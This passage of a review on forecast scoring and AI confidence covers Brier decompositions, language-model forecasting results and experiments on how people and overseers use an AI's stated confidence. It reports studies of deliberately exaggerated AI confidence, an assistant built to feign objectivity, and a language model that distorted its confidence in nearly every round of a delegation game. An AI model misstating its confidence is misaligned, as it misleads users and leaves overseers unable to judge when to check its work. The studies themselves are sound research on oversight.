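| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

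The percentages for superforecasters are large partly because their errors were small to begin with. A forecast of 0.98 for something that happens has a penalty of 0.0004, and rounding it to 0.75 raises the penalty to 0.0625. On the median question, rounding to two grades made superforecasters' scores 142% worse, and rounding to seven equal grades made them 10% worse. Friedman and colleagues got similar results when they replaced each forecast with the average forecast in its grade, so badly placed midpoints don't explain the loss.

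Rounding made ordinary forecasters' most extreme probabilities slightly more accurate on the median question, which fits Moore and colleagues' finding that people claimed certainty too often. The ability to use fine distinctions did not depend on education or numeracy once Friedman and colleagues controlled for forecasting skill. People who had training or worked in teams could use finer distinctions.

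How much rounding affects an overseer's decisions depends on where the boundaries between grades fall. Suppose a screen shows a model's confidence as low, medium or high, with "high" starting at two thirds. An overseer who checks any answer with more than a one-in-three chance of being wrong loses nothing, because the boundary matches that threshold. But an overseer with a threshold of one in twelve needs to tell 0.95 from 0.75, and the screen shows both as "high".

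### Scoring mixed and changing questions

Murphy's decomposition compares each group of forecasts with an overall rate. That rate makes sense for rain, but not for a tournament about elections, epidemics and share prices, where it depends on how the questions are worded. Asking whether a president will stay in office instead of whether the president will leave reverses the answer. Rewording half of the questions this way changes the overall rate, and therefore the uncertainty and resolution terms, although the forecasts are no better or worse.

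Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, avoid this problem by putting the possible answers to each question in a random order, calculating the decomposition, and averaging the results over many shuffles. Shuffling doesn't change the Brier score. For questions with two answers, the overall rate tends towards 0.5, which has no meaning in itself but is the same for every forecaster. Questions with fewer answers than the rest get dummy answers with a probability of zero.

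Forecasts that change over time need weights. If there are J questions and question j stays open for nⱼ days, each day's forecast on that question has a weight of 1/(J × nⱼ). A question open for a year then counts as much as one open for a week.

Merkle and Hartman applied the method to four forecasting systems from the IARPA tournament that each made daily forecasts on the same 76 questions. Scores again run from 0 to 2.

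| System | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.198 | 0.607 | 0.353 |
| 2 | 0.149 | 0.597 | 0.320 |
| 3 | 0.138 | 0.573 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.136 | 0.553 | 0.349 |

System 1 had the best resolution and the worst Brier score. Perfect recalibration would have put it first, with a score of about 0.16, ahead of 0.17 for System 2 and 0.22 for System 4. An organisation that could recalibrate the forecasts should therefore have considered System 1, although the differences are small for a test of only 76 questions.

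Evaluators of AI confidence can usually skip the shuffling, since whether a model's answer is right doesn't depend on how someone orders the options. They still need the weights when an agent revises its confidence many times during one task, because otherwise the longest tasks would dominate the score.

### Language models as forecasters

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six language models on 3,000 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. The models saw only the question and could not search for news. On events from mid-2025 onwards, the four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, while a constant forecast at the overall rate would have scored 0.216. The newer Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than Opus 4.1.

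Li and colleagues also report Murphy's terms for Opus, before and after the approximate end of its training data:

| Events | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the end of 2024 | 0.023 | 0.048 | 0.233 | 0.207 |
| From 30 June 2025 | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.215 | 0.193 |

Opus had a better Brier score on the later events, which it could not have read about, but mostly because the uncertainty term was lower. A constant forecast also scored better on those events. Opus's score was about 11% better than the constant forecast's on the earlier events and 10% better on the later ones. Opus separated the later events less well and was better calibrated on them, though the error ranges for the earlier and later events overlap on both terms. It may have half-remembered some of the earlier events, which would have helped it tell them apart but also made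 it overconfident.

The models also tended to be wrong about the same events. The squared errors of two Claude models had an average correlation of 0.53 on earlier events and 0.75 on later ones, so agreement between two such models is weak evidence that a forecast is right.

Systems that can search do much better. ForecastBench, a continuing test of human and AI forecasters, rescales the Brier score so that higher is better. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reproduces its leaderboard of 20 April 2026, on which the median superforecaster forecast scored 70.9 and the best AI system 67.9. That system adjusted its forecasts towards the crowd's, and a model that received the crowd's forecast and answered without searching scored 67.8, so some of the AI systems' success comes from human judgment. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by July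 the Forecasting Research Institute could no longer find a statistically significant difference between AI agents and skilled human forecasters on the test. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

Results from the forecasting site Metaculus are similar. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to rule out chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. A team of all 274 bots did worse than the team of ten, losing to the professionals by 12 points.

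These leaderboards rank forecasters by total score, so they don't show whether AI systems caught up through better calibration or better resolution. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) provides some evidence about models in training. It applies the bias, information and noise model to language models trained with different scoring rules as rewards. The model rewarded with the Brier score gained more from information than any other model did and little from reduced noise, whereas people had benefited mainly from noise reduction.

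### From forecasters to overseers

A tournament scores forecasters on the probabilities they state, not on how other people use them. The Canadian analysts' numbers appeared only in internal drafts and were left out of the finished reports that policymakers read. Their AUROC of 0.94 therefore shows how well they distinguished events that happened from events that didn't, but not whether their forecasts improved any decisions.

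Experiments in which people forecast with a model's help come closer to oversight, because the forecaster also has to judge the model's advice. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) reports that language-model assistants made people's forecasts more accurate. The researchers also built a deliberately bad assistant, instructed to ignore base rates, take extreme positions and pretend to be objective. This assistant is a useful test of oversight because people have to notice that its confident advice is poor, though the accuracy of their forecasts alone doesn't show whether they noticed.

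Tournament forecasters also learned how every question turned out and how their forecasts scored. Overseers often get no such feedback on the answers they accept without checking. Moore and colleagues strongly suspect that regular feedback helped their forecasters, and they note that daily life rarely provides it. They can't confirm this from their data, because everyone received feedback and people with three years' experience were no better calibrated than those with one. The Canadian analysts had no systematic scoring, and Mandel and Barnes think that feedback would have shown the analysts they could be less cautious.

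Moore and colleagues asked the volunteer forecasters to rate their own expertise on each question, and the ratings had little relation to accuracy or calibration. If overseers resemble these volunteers, a reviewer who overrules a model because the subject feels familiar may be relying on a signal with very little resolution.

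## Experiments that change how well calibrated the confidence is

In theory, an overseer who knows that a model's confidence is always too high can mentally lower every value without losing information. To test whether people do this, researchers have to change the confidence values while keeping their order and the model's answers the same.

It is hard to change calibration without changing accuracy and resolution too. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses two simulated assistants, one calibrated and one overconfident, whose confidence values are spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.95. The calibrated assistant's chance of being right equals its confidence, while the overconfident one's chance lies somewhere between 0.5 and its confidence. This also lowers the overconfident assistant's accuracy from 72.5% to 65% and its resolution from 0.017 to 0.0075. If people do worse with that assistant, the reason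 may be its lower accuracy or resolution rather than its miscalibration.

### Ten points too high or too low

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify photographs as New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and made a final choice. The "AI" was a script that was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its confidence averaged 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third. People without help were right about 65% of the time. Participants practised on ten photographs and then judged 30 more, without ever learning which answers were right.

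In a second experiment, the researchers told 126 new participants in advance whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and revealed the right answers during practice.

| Average confidence | Warning and practice feedback | Accuracy gained from advice | Switched to wrong advice | Did not switch to right advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 6.5 points | 29.6% | 83.3% |
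| 70% | No | 11.9 points | 28.2% | 73.0% |
| 80% | No | 7.2 points | 41.3% | 73.2% |
| 60% | Yes | 7.0 points | 32.1% | 80.3% |
| 70% | Yes | 12.5 points | 29.1% | 72.7% |
| 80% | Yes | 8.0 points | 31.6% | 80.4% |

The last column is high partly because it seems to include photographs that participants had already got right.

Without a warning, people took more wrong advice when the AI was overconfident and passed up more right advice when it was underconfident. If every group had started at about 65% accuracy, the group whose AI's confidence matched its accuracy would have finished at about 77%, better than either the people or the AI alone. The other two groups would have finished at about 72%. Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident one recognised that its confidence was miscalibrated.

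With the warning and feedback, about three quarters of participants recognised the miscalibration, but their accuracy hardly improved. People with the overconfident AI followed less of its wrong advice, but also less of its right advice. People who knew that the AI was underconfident did not follow it significantly more often. Trust in the AI's answers fell in both groups, from 5.2 to 4.4 out of 7 with the overconfident AI and from 5.0 to 4.4 with the underconfident one, even though the answers were as accurate as before. Participants seem to have treated bad confidence figures as a sign of a bad AI instead of adjusting the figures. The wording of the overconfidence warning may have contributed, because its example described a gap of 20 points, twice the real one.

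Each confidence value lay within 15 points of its group's average, but Li and colleagues don't report how the values related to correctness, so it is unclear whether discrimination was the same in all the groups. If the values were unrelated to correctness, even the "well-calibrated" AI was calibrated only on average, and people could only have used its confidence to decide how much weight to give the AI in general.

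### Recalibrating real forecasts

In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) came closer to changing calibration alone. They trained neural networks to predict rain in Australia and loan repayment, then recalibrated the forecasts with isotonic regression. Expected calibration error fell from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans, while the networks' accuracy barely changed. Discrimination also stayed nearly the same, because isotonic regression keeps the forecasts in the same order, apart from some ties.

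The participants were American online workers, 150 in the rain task and 175 in the loan task. Each saw 20 forecasts from one version of the system and learned the real outcome after each decision. In the rain task, people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the loan task, they rated how likely they were to approve a loan, first without the forecast and then with it, and they earned a bonus for good decisions.

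Recalibration had no significant effect on people's trust in the system or on how closely their ratings followed its forecasts. This is unsurprising, because few participants could have detected an average calibration error of six to nine points. Over 20 cases that each have a 50% chance, luck alone typically moves the observed rate by about 11 points.

Nizri and colleagues also tested a version that deliberately exaggerated the calibrated forecasts. It drew on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people treat risk, in which a stated probability p feels like

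w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.71, a value taken from a survey of Americans, a probability of 0.9 feels like 0.79 and 0.1 feels like 0.17. The study therefore pushed each forecast towards 0 or 1 so that it would feel like the calibrated probability. In both tasks, people's ratings then followed the forecasts significantly more closely than with plain recalibration.

Their decisions were not necessarily better. Nizri and colleagues don't report how accurate the final decisions were. They measured the correlation between forecasts and ratings, which would be perfect even for someone who copied every forecast blindly. Spreading the forecasts out can also raise the correlation by itself, because the same random variation in people's ratings then matters less. But participants did pay attention to outcomes. The correlation was significantly lower when the researchers showed similarly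 exaggerated forecasts with randomly chosen outcomes.

### Exaggerating on purpose

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022), showed that exaggerating the confidence of advice can make people's final answers more accurate. They used four two-choice tasks: dating paintings, recognising American cities, spotting sarcasm in online comments and guessing people's income level from census data. The advice was the average of earlier participants' answers, used as a stand-in for an AI. Before its confidence was exaggerated, it was roughly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.074.

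They first gave this advice unaltered to between 49 and 79 people per task, who answered each question before and after seeing it.

| Task | People alone | People with advice | Advice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 63.7% | 75.5% | 90.1% |
| Cities | 70.7% | 77.1% | 87.5% |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 76.1% | 78.1% |
| Census | 70.1% | 73.6% | 78.1% |

The advice helped in every task, but people would have done better still by always following it. They changed their response only about half of the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues trained one small neural network to predict when people would change their response and another to predict by how much. They then searched for the distortion of confidence that would give the best final answers according to these two networks. If c is the original confidence in the recommended answer and c′ is the confidence shown, the distortion has the form

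log(c′ / (1 − c′)) = α × log(c / (1 − c)) + β

The log-odds, the logarithm of c / (1 − c), is 0 at a confidence of 0.5 and grows without limit as confidence approaches 1. The number α stretches the differences between confidence values, and β raises them all. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, 0.5 becomes 0.73 and 0.8 becomes 0.92. The order of the confidence values stays the same as long as α is positive, so this study did hold discrimination fixed.

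The researchers then recruited 50 new participants in the US for each task and randomly showed them either the original or the distorted confidence. Accuracy rose more with the distorted version in nearly all the tasks. They repeated two of the tasks in Britain with 50 people each, and the distorted version improved final accuracy by 8.5 points for art and 1.7 for cities. The improvement across both countries was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

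Exaggeration helps because it offsets people's tendency to give their own opinion too much weight. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* describes a simple case in which a person follows advice only if its confidence exceeds their own by more than ten points. If this person is 70% sure of one answer and a calibrated model is 78% sure of the other, they keep their own answer even though the model's is more likely to be right. With α = 1 and β = 1, the model's confidence appears as 91%, and they switch. But the same distortion does harm when the model is only 60% sure, because its confidence appears as just over 80% and the person switches to the worse answer.

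Exaggerating the model's confidence therefore works best when the model is usually the better judge. This may explain why overconfidence helped here but hurt in the experiment by Li and colleagues, where the AI was only about five points more accurate than the people. In this experiment, the AI's lead ranged from 5 points for sarcasm to 26 for art, and the benefit was larger for art and cities, where the advice was most accurate. Exaggeration pushes people towards accepting the model's answers in general, which is not enough for an overseer whose job is to catch the model's errors.

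Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their method can mislead users and say it is not yet suitable for practical use. The deception matters most to someone who takes the figures literally. An overseer who considers a missed error as bad as 12 checks will check any answer with a confidence below about 0.92. With α = 1 and β = 1, an answer with a true confidence of 0.85 appears as 0.94, so the overseer accepts it. The expected loss is equivalent to 0.15 × 12 = 1.8 checks, compared with one check if the overseer had seen the true confidence. Li and colleagues add that someone with a stake in the decision could use the same technique to steer people into choices that harm them.

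The method also depends on users not adapting. Vodrahalli and colleagues told participants that the advice was about 80% accurate but gave no feedback on individual questions, so participants couldn't learn that answers shown with 92% confidence were right less often than that. With feedback, people might learn to discount the figures, and then the exaggeration would stop working or the designer would have to keep increasing it.

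### Learning to correct miscalibrated confidence

*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested directly whether people can learn such corrections. In each of 50 rounds, 200 participants recruited online watched coloured dots for one second, saw an AI's judgment of which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence, and said whether the AI was right. They found out immediately whether their answer was correct, and earned one cent if it was. Each colour always had the same number of dots, so only the AI's confidence could help participants answer correctly.

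The AI was right half the time in all four conditions. For each answer, the researchers drew the log-odds of the AI's confidence from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. The averages for right and wrong answers were always two units apart, but their positions varied between conditions. In the reversed condition, the AI was more confident when wrong.

| Condition | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, rounds 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, rounds 41–50 |
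|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.73 | 0.27 | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 0.88 | 0.50 | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 0.50 | 0.12 | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 0.27 | 0.73 | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people did as well with the overconfident and underconfident signals as with the standard one. People with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first, but in the last ten rounds they accepted 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones.

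The reversed signal was much harder to learn. Like the forecasts of Yates's backwards stock analyst, it lost no resolution, so a perfect learner would have done as well with it as with the standard one. But 44% of the participants failed to learn it, meaning their accuracy over the last 20 rounds was 60% or lower. In each of the other conditions, fewer than 15% failed.

To explain these results, Li and Steyvers assume that a person converts the AI's stated confidence c into a perceived chance v that it is right:

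log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the person's baseline trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to its confidence. At the start, b averaged 0.60 and w averaged 0.69, so people thought the AI had about a 65% chance of being right when its confidence was 50%. After each round, they compare v with the outcome g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and adjust both numbers:

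new b = b + αb × (g − v)

new w = w + αw × (g − v) × log(c / (1 − c))

The learning rates αb and αw determine the size of each adjustment, and they can differ between right and wrong answers. Someone with the average starting values who sees a confidence of 0.9 thinks the AI has an 89% chance of being right. If the AI is wrong, the average learning rates in the overconfident condition (0.46 for b and 0.05 for w) lower b to 0.19 and w to 0.59. The next time this person sees 0.9, they think the chance is about 82%.

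For the overconfident AI, people mainly had to lower b, which fell from 0.62 to −1.9. For the underconfident AI, b rose from 0.57 to 2.5. In both cases w also increased, as people discovered how informative the confidence was. For the reversed signal, w had to become negative. It reached −2.15 on average among people who learned, but stayed near zero among those who didn't, who ended up mostly ignoring the AI's confidence. After the AI's errors, the learning rate for w was 0.50 among the learners and 0.015 among the others. Li and Steyvers sorted people by how well they had learned, so these rates describe the difference between the groups more than they explain it.

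Their equation has the same form as the distortion that Vodrahalli and colleagues used. Someone who learned w = 1/α and b = −β/α would therefore exactly undo the exaggeration and again give the advice too little weight.

The task was also unusually easy to learn. The standard, overconfident and underconfident signals had an AUROC of about 0.998 before rounding, whereas the coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested barely beat chance. The best possible strategy would have been right 97% of the time. Even the "standard" signal was not calibrated, because answers shown with a confidence of 0.6 were right about 96% of the time. Participants were learning where to draw a line between two almost separate groups, which takes far fewer examples than learning whether answers shown with a confidence of 0.9 are right 80% of the time. Each participant also saw about 25 wrong answers, compared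 with the two or three they would have seen in 50 answers from a model with 95% accuracy.

Participants could not judge the dots themselves, so the experiment measures how well people learn to read a signal, not how well they combine it with their own knowledge. Li and Steyvers also note that learning would probably be harder if feedback came late or not at all.

### After a run of confident errors

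Each AI in that experiment was miscalibrated in the same way throughout. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) studied what happens when miscalibration appears and then goes away. Participants saw 60 made-up questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and confidence. They bet up to ten cents on whether each answer was right and then learned the outcome. Normally, the AI was right 70% of the time, and its confidence was 45% to 85% when it was right and 20% to 55% when it was wrong. For one group, the AI got questions 11 to 15 all wrong with 70% to 100% confidence, and for another it got them all right with 10% to 40% confidence.

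| Questions 11–15 | Average winnings per question afterwards |
|---|---|
| Normal | 5.2 cents |
| Right, with low confidence | 4.2 cents |
| Wrong, with high confidence | 4.0 cents |

The AI behaved normally for the last 45 questions in all three groups. People who had seen the confident errors still bet less on average (about five cents, compared with seven in the normal group) and made fewer correct judgments (78%, compared with 89%). Unexpectedly low confidence reduced bets by less.

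In another test, with one to nine confident errors, later winnings fell to 2.9 cents per question after nine errors. After question 40, people became better at judging the answers again but kept their bets low. Some of this caution was reasonable, since nobody had told them the errors were over. The five bad answers changed accuracy and discrimination as well as calibration, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of miscalibration.

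Dhuliawala and colleagues also mixed trivia with mathematics and put the confident errors in only one subject. Bets fell by 0.94 cents in that subject and by 0.53 cents in the other. People can therefore partly adjust their trust by subject, but some of the distrust spreads to the subject without the confident errors. If a model were overconfident about law but well calibrated about arithmetic, overseers would check its arithmetic too often.

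A model might also have an incentive to misstate its confidence. *The Confidence Game* (2026) analyses a two-period game in which people can delegate to an AI agent, and finds that truthful reporting is not an equilibrium. When a current language model played the game, it distorted its confidence in nearly every situation, always in the same direction. The distortion eliminated most of the possible gains from delegation, mainly because it removed information that even a sophisticated user could not recover.

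### When nobody reveals the answer

Li and colleagues gave no feedback during the 30 photographs that counted, to imitate real work. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference feedback makes. The experiment varied a language model's accuracy, not its calibration, but learning to discount a bad adviser should be easier than learning to rescale an adviser's confidence.

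In one experiment, students discussed four reasoning questions with a model that argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. The model then argued for the wrong answer to a fifth question, which the students had already answered correctly and with high confidence. Among students who were told the right answer after each conversation, the model persuaded 67% of those it had previously helped and 21% of those it had misled. Students who got no feedback did not become more sceptical after being misled four times. The model persuaded 48% of them, compared with 38% of those it had helped, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

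Even with feedback, people did not always learn enough. In an earlier experiment, a model was wrong four times out of four, and students found out each time. It still persuaded 61% of them on the final question, which was one they had been unsure about.

Jones and colleagues argue that quick and clear feedback may be rare outside the laboratory. People usually consult a model about things they don't know, so they have trouble spotting its errors. The results of financial or career advice arrive late and depend on many other things, and some historical and personal questions never get a definite answer. Overseers of difficult work often have the same problem. A reviewer may not learn for months that a contract clause or a piece of code was wrong, and by then may not remember how confident the model was.

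Random checks can supply some of the missing feedback. But an organisation could use the same checks to recalibrate the model's confidence before overseers see it, which would leave them with less to correct in their heads.

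## Experiments that change how well confidence separates right from wrong answers

To measure how much people benefit from better discrimination, researchers have to hold an AI's accuracy steady while widening the gap between its confidence in right answers and in wrong ones. Li and Steyvers did this in *Beyond Accuracy*, after working out how much an ideally rational person could benefit.

### When to follow the AI

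Their model comes from signal detection theory, which describes how observers tell signals from noise. Suppose an AI is right with probability θ, and let x be the log-odds of its confidence, log(c / (1 − c)). When the AI is right, x comes from a bell curve with average μ₁. When it is wrong, x comes from a bell curve with a lower average, μ₀. Both curves have standard deviation σ. Discrimination then depends only on the distance between the curves, d = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ:

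AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The AUROC is 0.5 when d is 0, because the curves coincide, and 0.76 when d is 1.

Bayes' rule turns the AI's confidence into the chance that its answer is right:

log-odds of being right = log(θ / (1 − θ)) + (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ² × (x − (μ₁ + μ₀)/2)

Now suppose a person has the same chance h of being right on every question. They should follow the AI whenever its chance of being right is higher than h, and otherwise keep their own answer. The two chances are equal at the switch point:

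x* = (μ₁ + μ₀)/2 + σ²/(μ₁ − μ₀) × [log(h / (1 − h)) − log(θ / (1 − θ))]

Someone who uses this switch point will be right with probability

joint accuracy = θ[1 − Φ(r)] + h[θΦ(r) + (1 − θ)Φ(r + d)]

where r = [log(h / (1 − h)) − log(θ / (1 − θ))]/d − d/2. The first term covers the AI's right answers that the person accepts. The second covers the questions on which the person keeps their own answer, because Φ(r) of the AI's right answers and Φ(r + d) of its wrong ones fall below the switch point.

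In a hypothetical case, a person is right 55% of the time and an AI is right 66% of the time, with μ₁ = 1, μ₀ = 0 and σ = 1. The switch point is a confidence of 0.51. Over 1,000 questions, the person accepts 549 of the AI's 660 right answers and 165 of its 340 wrong ones. On the other 286 questions, they rely on themselves and get 157 right. The total is 706 right answers, or 70.6%, compared with 66% if they always followed the AI.

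Joint accuracy depends on d but not on the positions of the curves. If the AI were more confident about everything, with μ₁ = 2 and μ₀ = 1, the switch point would rise to 0.74 and joint accuracy would still be 70.6%, provided the person knew that the switch point had moved. Someone who kept using 0.51 would be right only 68.4% of the time and would lose almost half the benefit of the AI's confidence.

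### Counting coloured dots

To test the theory, Li and Steyvers recruited 110 people in the United States. In each of 100 rounds, participants watched a three-second animation of dots in four colours, with 150 dots of one colour and 100 of each of the others. They named the most common colour and rated their confidence. They then saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, could revise their answer, and learned the right colour. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five AIs, so each AI had only 21 to 23 users.

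The last column of the table applies the formula to each group's accuracy before advice.

| AI accuracy | AUROC | People before advice | People after advice | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

Among the four AIs with the same accuracy, better discrimination led to more accurate final answers (p < 0.001). It also produced complementarity, where people using an AI do better than either the people or the AI alone. People using the AI with an AUROC of 0.99 were 12 points more accurate than the AI, which was itself more accurate than they were on their own. With an AUROC of 0.50, they were one point more accurate than the AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

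The people came close to the formula's predictions, although the formula does not set a strict upper limit. It assumes that people are equally sure about every animation, so someone who knows when their own judgment is good can do better than it predicts. Li and Steyvers also derive a version in which the person's confidence varies.

The AI that was right 55% of the time helped people more than the AIs that were right 66% of the time and had AUROCs of 0.50, 0.76 and 0.89. Li and Steyvers call this an inversion because the less accurate AI is the better assistant. Its lead over the AI with an AUROC of 0.89 was five points, probably in part because its users were more accurate before they saw any advice. The formula predicts a lead of three points for these two groups of users, and 1.5 points if both groups had been 55% accurate before the advice.

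The 55% AI is somewhat artificial because it is so often wrong, yet its confidence separates its right and wrong answers so well. According to the signal-detection model, when its confidence was below the switch point for a person who is right 55% of the time, its answer was right only about 6% of the time. Picking one of the other three colours at random would have been right about 31% of the time. By doing this whenever its confidence was low, the AI could have raised its accuracy to about 66%, the same as the other AIs. A real classifier that chose the most probable of four colours would already use this information. On open-ended questions, where doubt about one answer doesn't point to another, an AI could have modest accuracy and still recognise its errors very well.

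Real models also separate their right answers from their wrong ones much less well than the best AIs in the experiment. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites a method that measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, which had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 pairings of language model and task. In the experiment, raising the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.76 added two points to people's final accuracy, while raising it from 0.76 to 0.99 added nine.

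### Did calibration change as well?

Li and Steyvers do not report calibration error for the five AIs, so discrimination may not have been the only thing that varied. Their equations show that it is hard to change discrimination without also changing calibration. Confidence is perfectly calibrated only if μ₁ − μ₀ equals σ² and the midpoint between the curves equals the log-odds of the AI's accuracy. An AI with a higher AUROC therefore needs a wider spread of confidence to stay calibrated.

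| AUROC | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 66% | 66% |
| 0.76 | 76% | 54% |
| 0.89 | 90% | 30% |
| 0.99 | 99.8% | 0.9% |

A calibrated AI with an accuracy of 66% would need these values. The AI with an AUROC of 0.50 was miscalibrated if it showed any confidence other than a constant 66%. An AI with an AUROC of 0.99 would have been far too cautious if it showed, say, 80% when right and 40% when wrong.

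Some of the differences between the groups could therefore have come from calibration. Calibration probably wasn't the main cause, because participants saw the right answer after each of 100 rounds, and people can learn to correct for a consistently overconfident or underconfident AI in about 50 rounds. But the experiment doesn't show how much an improvement in discrimination would help overseers who get no feedback and have to guess where the switch point is.

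### When the person can't do better

Discrimination is useful only if the person has a better option when the AI is unsure. Li and Steyvers illustrate this with a person whose accuracy is 1%. Such a person should nearly always follow the AI, so the final accuracy is almost the same as the AI's. If the AI is 66% accurate, raising the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.99 adds only about a tenth of a percentage point to the final accuracy.

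They describe this person's 1% accuracy as chance performance, which is true only for a question with about 100 possible answers. Someone who guesses among four colours is right 25% of the time, which is enough to make discrimination useful. With the same AI, joint accuracy under the formula rises from 66.3% at an AUROC of 0.76 to 72.6% at 0.99, because even a guess is better than an answer that is almost certainly wrong. The limit therefore matters most for open-ended work, such as writing a proof or translating an unfamiliar language, where a non-expert overseer has almost no chance of getting it right.

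### Pairing people with image classifiers

In an earlier test of the theory, Li and Steyvers combined real human and machine judgments (*The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*). Their data came from 145 people who had each sorted 200 distorted photographs into 16 categories and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image classifiers, each trained further for four different lengths of time, had labelled the same photographs.

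The researchers paired every version of every classifier with every person. For each pair, they replaced both sides' confidence with the share of answers at that confidence level that had been right, and a rule chose the answer with the higher share. Nobody saw anyone else's answer, so the study measures how much information the person and the classifier had between them, not how well people use advice.

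The pairs' joint accuracy had a correlation of 0.92 with the theory's predictions. After controlling for the accuracy of the person and the classifier, pairs did better when the classifier discriminated better, and the person's discrimination had a similar effect. Differences in original calibration can't explain these results, because the rule recalibrated both sides first. But the researchers recalibrated using the same photographs they used to score the pairs, so the absolute accuracies are somewhat inflated.

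The effect of the classifier's discrimination was about half as large as the theory predicted (0.07 against 0.15). One likely reason is that the theory assumes people are equally accurate whether the classifier's confidence is high or low. Badly distorted photographs are hard for both people and the classifier, so people often do poorly on the same photographs where the classifier's confidence is low. In the dot experiment, every animation had the same numbers of dots, which made this problem much smaller.

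Accuracy and discrimination also tend to improve together. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers report a correlation of 0.90 between them for the image classifiers at one level of distortion, and 0.84 for 102 variants of open language models on a reading test. But there were exceptions, including three Llama models with low accuracy and high AUROC, so it is worth measuring both when choosing between models.

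### Logic puzzles and the meaning of "calibrated"

One recent experiment seems to show a large benefit from calibration. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answers. The AI was right on ten of the 20 puzzles. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the AI's confidence was "calibrated" and by only 2 points where it was "miscalibrated".

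However, Fregosi and colleagues applied these words to single answers. They called the answers to 8 puzzles calibrated because each was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. They called 7 miscalibrated because each was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. The other 5 answers had medium confidence.

Calibration compares a stated probability with a rate, so a single answer can't be calibrated in the usual sense. Under this scheme, even a calibrated AI has to give some answers that count as miscalibrated. Model B from the discussion of the Brier score is perfectly calibrated, with a confidence of 0.9 on 800 answers and 0.4 on 200. If 0.9 is high and 0.4 is low, 160 of its 1,000 answers would count as miscalibrated, namely the 80 wrong ones at 0.9 and the 80 right ones at 0.4. If B had made no errors at 0.9, all 800 of those answers would count as calibrated,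 even though B would have been underconfident about them.

In effect, the experiment compares puzzles where the AI was confident when right and hesitant when wrong with puzzles where the reverse was true. The AUROC, a measure of discrimination, is 1 for the first set and 0 for the second. Anyone who tends to follow confident advice and ignore hesitant advice will do better on the first set, because they will accept right answers and reject wrong ones there, and do the opposite on the second.

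The overlap shows in the measures of bias that Fregosi and colleagues report. Their index of how often people gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one was 0.46 for both miscalibrated and high-confidence advice, and 0.14 for both calibrated and low-confidence advice. The figures match because "miscalibrated" and "high-confidence" mean the same thing when the advice is wrong.

Participants saw both sets of puzzles mixed together, so they couldn't tell which set a puzzle belonged to. Across both sets, the AI's confidence was high or low on 15 puzzles. On 8 of them it was high when the answer was right or low when the answer was wrong, which is little better than chance. The 18-point difference therefore shows how strongly people respond to expressed confidence, and so how much harm a confident error can do, rather than how much an organisation would gain by recalibrating a model.

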